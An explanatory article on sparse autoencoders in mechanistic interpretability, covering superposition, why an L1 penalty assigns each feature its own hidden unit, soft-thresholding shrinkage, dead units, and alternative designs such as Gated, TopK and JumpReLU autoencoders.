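# Why L1-penalised sparse autoencoders give each feature its own hidden unit, and when superposed vectors can be recovered

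## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the standard basis

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list it learns during training, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks carry out their computations. Its oldest version keeps the sums short with an L1 penalty, which adds an amount to the training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute sizes of the terms. Under that penalty, the autoencoder tends to give each property of the input its own hidden unit.

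The idea comes from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced in 1996 to describe natural images with a few learned patterns at a time. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tried an L1 autoencoder on synthetic data in 2022. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) then developed the method further on language models.

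### Features as directions

When a language model processes text, each layer produces an activation vector y, a list of m numbers with one for each neuron. Most neurons are hard to interpret individually. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 produced short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 (under 2%) of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model.

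So researchers look instead at directions, which are fixed patterns across the neurons, each written as a vector f of length one. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents by adding some multiple of such a pattern to the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of most of the vocabulary, calls a representation linear when features combine in this way. If "the text is in Korean" has strength x₁ and "the text is a quotation" has strength x₂, the layer holds x₁f₁ + x₂f₂. Only this last step is linear; detecting that a text is a quotation may take a lot of nonlinear computation.

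The definition of a property is loose. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to", and concede that this is slightly circular. One direction is also not always enough to represent a property. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which need two dimensions each. The mathematics of sparse autoencoders assumes one direction per feature, so the theory is less useful where that assumption fails.

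### More features than neurons

Put the n feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix F. The activation vector is then

y = F x

where x is the list of n feature strengths. F has m rows, one for each neuron, and n columns, one for each feature. Superposition is the case in which n is larger than m: the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. An m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the columns must overlap. A readout that measures one feature by the dot product of its direction with y will then also pick up a little of the others, which is called interference.

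The equation y = F x gives m conditions on n unknowns, so when n is larger than m it has infinitely many solutions if it has any. We can sometimes still recover x because most of its entries are zero. Most texts are not in Korean, for example, and most passages contain no HTTP request. If at most k entries of x are non-zero (x is then "k-sparse"), most of the solutions are ruled out, and in good cases exactly one remains. It also helps that the number of directions nearly perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with m.

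Gradient descent does find such arrangements, at least in small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

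Definitions of superposition vary a little. Elhage and colleagues define it as the matrix FᵀF having no inverse, which is always the case when n exceeds m. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which every feature in the set must overlap with another and a single decoder must recover each feature's strength to within a stated error. It calls the superposition linear if a linear decoder can do this and non-linear otherwise. The plain sense, more features than dimensions, is more useful for studying when recovery is possible, because it does not assume that the features can be recovered.

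### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons, so the two terms shouldn't be used interchangeably, though they often are.

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Every feature direction has a non-zero entry for at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to at least two features. Now suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with values x₁ and x₂ and directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45°, the first neuron's activation becomes (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which makes both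 neurons polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the layer represents two features in two dimensions along perpendicular directions, and rotating back recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas the angles between feature directions do not.

Several features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which this happens even in layers with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, because the random initial weights happen to place several features on the same neuron and training does not separate them.

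In the rotated case, a linear map recovers x however many features are active. Under superposition, no linear map can recover every possible x, because F maps different lists of strengths to the same activation vector. A decoder therefore has to exploit sparsity, which requires a nonlinearity.

### The L1 autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network whose target output is its own input. The sparse kind has a single hidden layer, usually wider than the input. An encoder computes a code z from the activation vector, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of y:

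z = ReLU(W y + b)

output = D z

With p hidden units, W is a p × m matrix of weights, b is a list of p offsets called biases, and z has p entries, one for each hidden unit. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces each negative entry with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) for each entry t. Hidden unit j is therefore active only when the dot product of y with row j of W is greater than −bⱼ. The decoder matrix D has m rows and p columns, and column dⱼ is the direction that unit j adds to the output. The product D z = z₁d₁ + … + z_p d_p has the same form as y = F x. The set of columns of D is called the dictionary.

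Training adjusts W, b and D, while the studied network stays fixed, so as to minimise the average over many activation vectors of

‖y − D z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation vector and the output. The second is the L1 penalty. Here ‖z‖₁ means |z₁| + … + |z_p|, which is just the sum of the hidden units' activations, since ReLU never returns a negative number. The researcher chooses the positive number λ, which sets how strongly activity is penalised. If λ were 0, nothing would discourage the autoencoder from using all its units at once. If λ is high enough, the loss is lowest when every activation is zero, and the autoencoder reconstructs nothing.

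This loss contains neither F nor x. The autoencoder receives only activation vectors, so any match between its dictionary and the network's features is a by-product of reconstructing y with a small L1 penalty.

Doubling every column of D and halving every code leaves the output unchanged but halves the penalty. Without a limit on column length, training could shrink the penalty almost to zero while leaving just as many hidden units active. Conjecture therefore fixed every column at length one, and Bricken and colleagues also define their feature directions as unit vectors.

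Implementations differ in other details. Bricken and colleagues subtracted a learned offset from y before encoding and added it back after decoding. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 columns. Some later designs, such as that in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, control the number of active units directly instead of penalising activity.

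### Two standard bases

The standard basis of a layer is its set of coordinate axes, one for each neuron or unit. It is easy to confuse the standard basis of the studied network's layer, which has m neurons, with that of the autoencoder's hidden layer, which has p units. When people say that an L1 penalty aligns features with the standard basis, they mean the basis of the autoencoder's hidden layer.

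In a layer of 512 neurons, a feature's direction could have the same entry, 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, for every neuron. The feature is then spread as evenly as possible across the neurons, and no single neuron identifies it. A hidden unit whose decoder column holds those same 512 numbers can still represent only this feature. When only that feature is active, y has 512 non-zero entries and z has one.

The alignment claim is that each feature direction fᵢ has one column dⱼ that points the same way, and that hidden unit j is active exactly when feature i is present. Which unit gets which feature is arbitrary. The post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* describes this as the desirable outcome for three features and three hidden units, but argues that training can fail to reach it when two of the features sometimes occur together.

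In some layers, the coordinate axes don't matter. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹, the coordinates change but the model behaves exactly as before. They call a basis privileged when something in the architecture breaks this symmetry. In the autoencoder's hidden layer, ReLU breaks it by acting on each entry separately, and the L1 penalty breaks it because rotating a code generally changes its L1 norm, though not its ordinary length.

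Researchers have also tried to make activity sparse among the network's own neurons. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by putting an L1 penalty on the hidden layer, though this raised the loss. But when Bricken and colleagues later trained models with sparse activations, in the extreme case with one neuron active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

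They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four features are equally common and never occur together, each is followed by a different word, and the model has one on/off neuron. The usual loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can give the correct word a probability of 1 in a quarter of cases and ⅓ in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two features, the probability is always ½, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition. An autoencoder minimises squared distance, which does not necessarily create the same incentive, and Bricken and colleagues expect sparsity to work against superposition in the learned dictionary.

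### Three vectors in a plane

The smallest example that shows most of the difficulties has three features and two neurons:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A drawing of it has three arrows of length one starting from the centre of a page. The first points right, the second up and to the left, and the third down and to the left, with 120° between any two, so their tips form an equilateral triangle. Horizontal position is the activation of the first neuron, and vertical position is that of the second. Elhage and colleagues consider this the optimal arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features in a plane, and triangles appear in their trained models.

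Both neurons are polysemantic. The first has activation x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2, and the second has activation (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃). Any two of the arrows have dot product −1/2. The three arrows add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change y. For example, the sparse x = (1, 0, 0) and the dense x = (3, 2, 2) both give y = (1, 0).

Suppose an autoencoder has three hidden units, with weights set by hand to D = F, W = Fᵀ (so each row of W is one of the arrows) and b = 0. If the second feature is active with strength 2, then y = (−1, √3). The encoder computes W y = (−1, 2, −1), and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero. The resulting code, z = (0, 2, 0), has one active hidden unit, whereas y has two active neurons. The decoder returns 2f₂, which is exactly y, so the total loss is 2λ. Shi and colleagues point out that this works at any positive strength as long as only one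 feature is present. They add that when all three are present with equal strength, y is (0, 0), the same as when none are, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

Whoever set those weights already knew F. A real autoencoder starts from random weights and has only samples of y to go on, which leaves three questions open:

1. Where does the L1 penalty put the features? Many combinations of dictionary and code reproduce the same activation vectors, and it takes an argument to show that the cheapest one gives each feature its own hidden unit.
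2. If the feature vectors are known, when does y determine x? The answer has to depend on the angles between the vectors and on how many features are active at once.
3. Can the vectors themselves be learned from samples of y? A perfect method for computing codes from a known F would still be no help in finding F, and a different dictionary might fit the same data equally well.

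## Why the L1 cost is lowest when each feature has its own hidden unit

The reconstruction loss alone doesn't determine which hidden unit represents which feature. The L1 penalty often does, because it differs between codes that are equally accurate. This is easiest to work through in a simpler autoencoder than the one above, with no ReLU.

### Rotating the hidden layer

Suppose that the hidden layer is linear and the weights are tied, which means that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. The code is then z = W y and the output is WᵀW y. Now multiply the encoder by a p × p rotation matrix R, which satisfies RᵀR = I. The code becomes R z, but the output is

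(RW)ᵀ(RW) y = WᵀRᵀRW y = WᵀW y

exactly as before. Every rotation of the hidden layer therefore fits the data equally well. A penalty on the ordinary length of the code (its L2 norm) would not narrow the choice, because rotations preserve length.

The L1 norm of a feature's code depends on how the code is spread across the hidden units. If the autoencoder reconstructs a unit feature f exactly, then WᵀW f = f. The squared length of the code W f is fᵀWᵀW f = fᵀf = 1, so the code also has length one. With two hidden units, the code is (cos θ, sin θ) and its L1 norm is |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This is 1 when only one unit is active, 1.366 at 30° and 1.414 at 45°. With p units, the L1 norm is largest when the code is spread evenly. Each entry then has size 1/√p, so the norm is √p. In a layer of 10,000 units, that is 100 times the norm of a code that uses a single unit.

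To see that nothing is cheaper than a single unit, square the L1 norm:

(|z₁| + … + |z_p|)² = (z₁² + … + z_p²) + (the sum of |zᵢ||zⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j)

The first bracket is 1 because the code has length one. The second is zero only if at most one entry is non-zero. So the cost is at least 1, and it is exactly 1 only when a single hidden unit represents the whole feature. If the features are perpendicular, so are their codes, and a single rotation can align every feature with its own axis.

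Statisticians met the same problem in factor analysis, which describes many measured variables, such as answers to a personality questionnaire, as mixtures of a few hidden factors. The data determine the loadings (how strongly each variable depends on each factor) only up to a rotation, so the analyst looks for the rotation that makes them easiest to interpret. In 2004 and 2006, Jennrich studied component loss functions, which apply one function to the size of each loading and add up the results. The L1 norm is the simplest of these. Jennrich proved that if some rotation leaves each variable with at most one non-zero loading, that rotation minimises every component loss whose function is increasing and concave. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, proved that for L1 this minimum is also unique, apart from the order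 and signs of the factors, if the loading matrix has full column rank.

The guarantee covers only this perfect structure. Liu and colleagues give an example with seven variables and two factors, in which three of the variables depend on both factors. The L1 criterion is lowest at a rotation with fewer zeros than the true loadings, while the sum of the square roots of the loadings is lowest at the true loadings. They still recommend trying L1 first, because it is easier to minimise and the two criteria usually gave similar answers in their simulations and real data.

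In factor analysis, it is fine for many variables to load on the same factor, but researchers hope to avoid the corresponding outcome in an autoencoder, where many features share a hidden unit. In the linear layer above, sharing is impossible only because the features are perpendicular.

### A lower bound for unit-length columns

Features in superposition are not all perpendicular. A linear layer with tied weights that reconstructs them exactly also preserves the angles between them, so it can't map the three vectors f₁, f₂ and f₃, which are 120° apart, onto three perpendicular axes. The sparse autoencoder can, because of its ReLU, and it can be shown by a different argument that this arrangement has the lowest L1 penalty.

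Let every decoder column dⱼ have length one, and suppose that a single feature f is active with strength 1, so that y = f. Take any code z that reconstructs it, whatever the dictionary. The triangle inequality states that a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

1 = ‖f‖ = ‖z₁d₁ + … + z_p d_p‖ ≤ |z₁|‖d₁‖ + … + |z_p|‖d_p‖ = ‖z‖₁

Every code for f has an L1 cost of at least 1. The cost is exactly 1 only if all the non-zero terms zⱼdⱼ point the same way. These terms add up to f, so they must point in the direction of f. Since ReLU rules out negative activations, every column in use then equals f. When f has strength x, the same argument gives a minimum L1 cost of x.

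A column can't be parallel to two different features. So if each feature appears alone and every code reaches its minimum cost, no hidden unit is active for more than one feature. The proof makes no assumption about the angles between features, so it also works in superposition.

For instance, a dictionary whose columns point in both directions along the two neuron axes can reconstruct f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) from the columns (−1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations 1/2 and √3/2 and a total L1 cost of 1.366. With a column equal to f₂, the L1 cost is only 1. When the dictionary's columns are the three feature vectors, the L1 penalty also favours sparse codes over dense ones. For any positive t, the code (t, 1 + t, t) reconstructs f₂ as well as (0, 1, 0) does, because equal amounts of the three vectors cancel out, but its L1 cost is 1 + 3t instead of 1.

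The bound extends to real autoencoders, which don't reconstruct exactly. If a code has L1 norm s, with s at most 1, the output has length at most s, so it lies at least 1 − s away from f. The total loss is then at least (1 − s)² + λs, and again only columns equal to f reach this value. This holds for any λ below 2. Above that, the code with the lowest loss for a feature of strength 1 is all zeros.

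### Duplicate columns and long columns

Suppose that two columns both equal f. The codes (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) on those two units all reconstruct f and have an L1 norm of 1. So the L1 minimum ensures that each unit has only one feature, but several units can still share the same feature. Splitting f equally between the two units lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5 and raises the sum of square roots from 1 to 1.414. L1 is at the boundary between penalties that favour splitting and penalties that discourage it, so whether one of the duplicates ends up with the whole feature depends on how training unfolds.

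The proof also requires the columns to have length one. If the lengths can vary, the inequality bounds only the sum of |zⱼ|‖dⱼ‖, and a wrong column can have a lower L1 penalty than the right one. In the running example, −f₂ and −f₃ add up to f₁, so unit columns along −f₂ and −f₃ can reconstruct f₁ with a penalty of 2. If those two columns are three times as long, the penalty falls to 2/3, which is less than the penalty of 1 for a unit column equal to f₁. Fixing the lengths prevents this, as would multiplying each activation by the length of its column before adding up the penalty.

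### Conditions on the data

The proof covers features that appear one at a time. When several are active, the minimum L1 cost is the length of y, which can be less than the sum of the features' strengths. If two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, the L1 cost is 2 with a separate unit for each, but 1.414 with one column pointing halfway between them. In the linear layer with two hidden units, the axes remain the orientation with the lowest L1 cost as long as the two features coincide in fewer than about 41% of the samples that contain either. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes the related point that units become polysemantic because of how often features are present together, whether or not the features are correlated.

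Experiments by Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) are consistent with this condition. They trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on six categories, only one of which was present at a time, and each hidden unit came to represent a single category. They also trained networks on mixtures of six independent quantities, each spread uniformly over a range, so that all six were nearly always present. The hidden units in these networks stayed mixed at every strength of L1 penalty they tried.

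If two independent quantities are uniform between −1 and 1, each has an average absolute value of 1/2, so the average L1 cost is 1 when each has its own unit. Rotating the code by 45° lowers the average to 0.94. The rotation helps because the possible codes fill a square and codes of equal L1 norm form a diamond, so the square fits the diamond better when turned onto its corner. For quantities like these, the L1 cost is lowest when the units are as mixed as possible.

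The autoencoder must also have at least as many hidden units as there are features, since each feature needs its own column. Two columns with non-negative activations can produce only the vectors in the wedge between them, which is narrower than 180°. No such wedge contains all three arrows of the running example, so an autoencoder with two hidden units must reconstruct at least one arrow incorrectly.

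Even with enough units, training may not find the arrangement with the lowest L1 penalty. Features can share a unit by chance at the start of training, and Shi and colleagues note that a sparsity penalty can help to keep them together. The result also depends on λ. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), which applied an L1 penalty to the neurons of small networks, found that a weak penalty left more neurons polysemantic and a strong one made the networks worse at their task.

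### Data spread evenly on a circle

In all these examples, the data have special directions for the columns to match. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies data that have none, with points lying evenly around a circle in a plane. The autoencoder has four ReLU units, whose encoder weights form a cross with arms 90° apart. Each point activates at most the two units on either side of it, and the decoder reconstructs every point perfectly even if the whole cross is rotated by any angle φ.

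The L1 cost of a point at angle ψ is cos(φ − ψ) + sin(φ − ψ), after adding or subtracting right angles until φ − ψ lies between 0° and 90°. Turning the cross lowers the L1 cost of some points and raises it for others. Because the points cover the circle evenly, these changes cancel, and the average stays at 4/π ≈ 1.27 for every φ. The L1 penalty therefore has no effect on the orientation.

When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained autoencoders with 15 hidden units and an L1 penalty on rotationally symmetric data, only four units stayed active. These four formed a cross, but the penalty did not fix its direction. An L1 penalty can therefore make a code sparse without uniquely determining what each unit represents.

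This failure is mild because a uniform circle has no feature directions to recover. It also disappears when the data are less symmetric. If only four points remain, at the right, top, left and bottom of the circle, the average cost becomes cos φ + sin φ, which is lowest when the arms of the cross point straight at them. With more equally spaced points, such as the seven days of the week arranged in a circle, still only a finite number of orientations minimise the cost. According to Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, it is an open question how much symmetry is needed to remove the advantage of the axes.

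A circle can be represented at a lower L1 cost than that of the four-unit cross, in which each unit responds to half the circle. If units could respond to narrower arcs, 15 evenly spaced unit columns would bring the average cost down to about 1.015, again at every rotation. On such data, the L1 cost falls as the autoencoder uses more units to represent what a person might regard as a single circular property.

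### Axes that come from the activation function

The rotation argument began with a linear hidden layer, where only the penalty makes the axes special. ReLU makes them special even when λ is zero, because rotating before ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that afterwards keeps its length at 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (√2, 0), which has length √2 and which ReLU leaves unchanged. A rotated hidden layer therefore generally computes a different function.

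Elhage and colleagues caution that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with the axes but does not guarantee that they will. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function alone causes this alignment. Bird trained small autoencoders without regularisation on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). Their activation function was a version of tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh normally acts on each neuron's value, but here it acted on the activation vector's components along axes rotated away from the standard basis.

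To find out where the activation vectors pointed, Bird swept a narrow cone through the planes between pairs of axes and measured the share of vectors inside it. Before training, few vectors fell in the cone in any direction, but after training the share peaked along the rotated axes. In a network of ten neurons, sweeps using random axes or the standard basis gave no comparable signal. The simplest networks had no activation function before the measured layer, so squeezing by an activation function could not have produced the clusters directly. They must have come from the weights that the encoder learned.

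This is good evidence that the standard basis matters because we apply activation functions along it. But when Bird tried activation functions built on n + 1 evenly spread directions in n dimensions, the activations in the small networks clustered away from those directions. In some networks with ordinary perpendicular axes, the clustering was so loose that Bird could detect it only with a wider cone. A cluster along an axis also need not have a single meaning. Some axes seemed to track things like sky and water in the photographs, but others showed no such pattern.

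### Non-negativity and energy costs

ReLU also prevents activations from being negative, and Whittington and colleagues proved that this constraint can have some of the same effect as an L1 penalty. They wanted to explain why single neurons in the brain often respond to a single factor, such as an animal's location. In their model, the factors are independent, and each ranges from −a to a with an average of zero. A neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant baseline. The cost is the energy, which is the average squared activity of all the neurons, so it is based on the L2 norm.

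An L2 cost alone is the same for every rotation, but the baseline needed to keep activity from going below zero depends on the rotation. A neuron that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can fall to −1.4a, so it needs a baseline of 1.4a. A neuron that carries e₁ alone has the same variance but needs a baseline of only a. In general, the baseline is a times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is the same |cos θ| + |sin θ| as before, even though the cost has no explicit L1 term. For a fixed total variance, the energy is lowest when each neuron carries at most one factor. A second theorem extends this to networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, provided that the mixing keeps the factors perpendicular and equally scaled.

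The two complications with L1 also arise here. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight, have the same energy as the original. And if the outgoing weights can grow freely, dividing every activity by 10 and multiplying those weights by 10 cuts the energy by a factor of 100. A later correction to the paper prevented this rescaling by fixing the total size of the weights.

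The correction also added the assumption that the activities are a linear function of the factors. This assumption matters more for sparse autoencoders, and Whittington and colleagues show that the theorem is false without it. Their counterexample has two uniform factors and four ReLU units, arranged like the cross on the circle but turned by 45°, so that every unit responds to both factors. Its energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with outgoing weights of the same total size. Its energy is lower because one unit in each opposite pair handles the positive values and the other handles the negative ones, so the pair needs no baseline.

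In their simulations, non-negativity and energy costs still led to one factor per neuron in nonlinear networks, but the theorem does not explain those results. For the cross of ReLU units, the energy is the same at every angle, because the squared activities of each opposite pair sum to the square of the value they carry. The L1 cost of these four units depends on the angle. For perpendicular features that occur one at a time, it is lowest when each arm of the cross lies along a feature or its opposite.

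## How the L1 gradient produces exact zeros and a single winning unit

Giving each feature its own hidden unit minimises the L1 penalty, but training may not reach this arrangement because gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss. The slope of the L1 penalty stays the same size however small an activation becomes, so many activations end up at exactly zero and the rest end up too small.

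### One activation

Suppose that a hidden unit's column equals a unit-length feature f, and that this feature is active with strength a. If the unit has activation h ≥ 0, the squared error is ‖af − hf‖² = (a − h)², and the loss is

(a − h)² + λh

The slope with respect to h is −2(a − h) + λ, which is zero at h = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, that value is negative, so it isn't allowed. The slope is then positive for every allowed h, and the loss is lowest at h = 0. One formula covers both cases:

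h = max(a − λ/2, 0)

For a = 2 and λ = 1, the best activation is 1.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect reconstruction. This rule, which statisticians call soft thresholding, sets signals below the threshold to zero and moves all others towards zero by the same amount. It also underlies the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of regression with an L1 penalty.

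With a squared penalty, λh², the slope is −2(a − h) + 2λh and the best activation is a/(1 + λ). This is never zero unless a is. A third option is a fixed charge of λ for any active unit, whatever its activation. The best activation is then a itself if a² is greater than λ, and zero if a² is smaller. For λ = 1, the three penalties give:

| Signal a | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | Fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
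| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 10 |

When h is close to zero, the reconstruction loss pushes it up with a force of about 2a. The squared penalty pushes it down with a force of 2λh, which shrinks to zero with h, so even the weakest signal keeps the unit slightly active. The L1 penalty's downward force stays at λ however small h is, so h becomes exactly zero when 2a < λ.

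If several perpendicular columns are active, each activation follows this rule separately. If the columns overlap, the reduction depends on the angle between them. When two unit-length columns with dot product c are active, each activation shrinks by λ/(2(1 + c)). In the running example, f₁ and f₂ have dot product −1/2, so each activation shrinks by λ instead of λ/2. With both features at strength 2 and λ = 1, the code with the lowest loss is (1, 1, 0).

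### From gradient steps to exact zeros

Ordinary gradient descent has difficulty reaching a minimum at exactly zero. Suppose that a = 0.3 and λ = 1, so the best activation is zero, and that we adjust h directly in steps of 0.1 times the slope, with a penalty of λ|h|. Starting from h = 0.03, the first step takes h to −0.016. The penalty now pushes h upwards, and the second step takes it to 0.147. Smaller steps would overshoot by less but would still almost never land on zero.

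*Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* (Langford, Li and Zhang, 2008) describes this problem for models that update their weights after every example. A gradient step adds two floating-point numbers, and very few pairs add up to exactly zero. Rounding small weights to zero isn't a good solution, since a weight may be small only because it has had few updates so far.

Their solution splits each update in two. The model first takes a gradient step on the prediction loss alone, then moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. In the example, the first half moves h from 0.03 to 0.084, and the second half would subtract 0.1, so h stops at zero. On the next step, h rises to 0.06 and falls back to zero, where it stays. *Stabilized Sparse Online Learning for Sparse Data* (2016) identifies the second half as soft thresholding. Langford and colleagues also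 proved that with small enough steps, the average L1-penalised loss of their method comes close to the best achievable.

Sparse autoencoders usually train with ordinary gradient steps and still produce exact zeros. Training adjusts the encoder's weights and biases rather than h itself, and ReLU returns exactly zero whenever a unit's weighted sum plus its bias is negative. If a step overshoots and pushes this total below zero, the activation is still exactly zero, whether the total is −0.016 or −5.

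*Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) points out that ReLU with an encoder bias acts as a one-sided soft threshold. If row j of the encoder equals f and the bias is −λ/2, the unit computes max(a − λ/2, 0), which is the best activation at every strength. In the running example with λ = 1 and input y = 2f₂, biases of −0.5 give (−1.5, 1.5, −1.5) before ReLU and (0, 1.5, 0) after it.

Gradient descent moves the bias in this direction because of a simple balance. For each input that activates unit j, the slope of the loss with respect to bⱼ is

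−2 dⱼ·(y − Dz) + λ

The slope is zero for inputs that leave the unit inactive, so the bias keeps falling until the reconstruction is too short along dⱼ by an average of λ/2 over the inputs that activate the unit. ReLU would produce some zeros even without a penalty, as it did for the three arrows with biases of zero. The L1 penalty produces more by pushing weak responses below zero.

### Shrinkage and its remedies

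The missing λ/2 is called shrinkage, or feature suppression. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived it for a loss that divides the squared error by the dimension d of the activation vector, and found that a penalty coefficient c makes each activation too small by cd/2. They trained autoencoders with 2,048 hidden units on Pythia-70m, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries, using c = 0.002. The formula predicts that activations will be 0.512 too small regardless of the feature's strength, and that features weaker than 0.512 will produce no activation.

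In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the originals, while in the last layer they were almost full length. Wright and Sharkey then froze the encoder, so that the same units stayed active, and trained the decoder and a scaling factor for each unit without the penalty. This cut the squared error by about 9%. Substituting reconstructions for the real activations worsens the language model's text predictions, and the extra training removed about 24% of that damage.

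The constant reduction explains only part of what Wright and Sharkey measured. As the formula predicts, how much a unit's average activation rose was almost uncorrelated with the logarithm of its strength (−0.08). But the rise had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of how often the unit was active, and the formula predicts no correlation there. They suspect that interference between features also weakens activations, which training the decoder can't repair.

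A ReLU unit has a single bias for two jobs. Lowering the bias removes false alarms, but it also subtracts the same amount from correct activations. Three later designs separate the jobs:

- Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use one computation to choose the active units and another to set their activations, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first.
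- TopK autoencoders, the design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.
- JumpReLU autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set values below a learned threshold to zero, leave larger values unchanged, and penalise the number of active units instead of their activations.

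JumpReLU uses the fixed penalty for each active unit from the table. This penalty is harder to train with because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves the number of active units the same, so the penalty's slope is zero. But over many inputs, some values lie close to the threshold, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues use these to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved.

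There is good evidence that these designs fix shrinkage. In the Gated experiments, reconstructions had about the right length, while ordinary L1 autoencoders produced reconstructions that were too short, and a stronger penalty made them even shorter. Gated autoencoders also needed about half as many active units for a comparable reconstruction.

The L1 penalty does harm beyond shrinking activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* kept the decoder and the choice of active units fixed in trained autoencoders and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the original activations in the L1 autoencoders, but not in the TopK ones. The correction closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the two designs, so the L1 autoencoders must also have had worse directions or a worse choice of active units. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and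 colleagues likewise found that rescaling an L1 autoencoder's activations did not make it perform as well as a Gated one.

### Units that stop firing

Exact zeros can also stop a hidden unit from learning. If a unit is inactive for every input, small changes to its encoder weights or bias don't change the output, so their gradients are zero. The gradient of its decoder column is zero too, because the decoder multiplies that column by an activation of zero. Such a unit is called "dead", and ordinary training can't directly reactivate it.

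The L1 penalty can cause dead units by lowering a unit's bias every time the unit fires. If a few large steps push the bias so low that no input activates the unit, the unit gets no gradient to raise it again. Some units are also dead because staying off gives the lowest loss, which is the case when a unit's feature is always weaker than λ/2. In Wright and Sharkey's L1 autoencoders, between 6 and 422 of the 2,048 units never fired, depending on the layer.

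Autoencoders without an L1 penalty also have dead units. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, up to 90% of the units in TopK models died without countermeasures. A unit counted as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million units by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead units to reconstruct the error left by the others. Bricken and colleagues instead gave dead units new weights from time to time, pointing them towards inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

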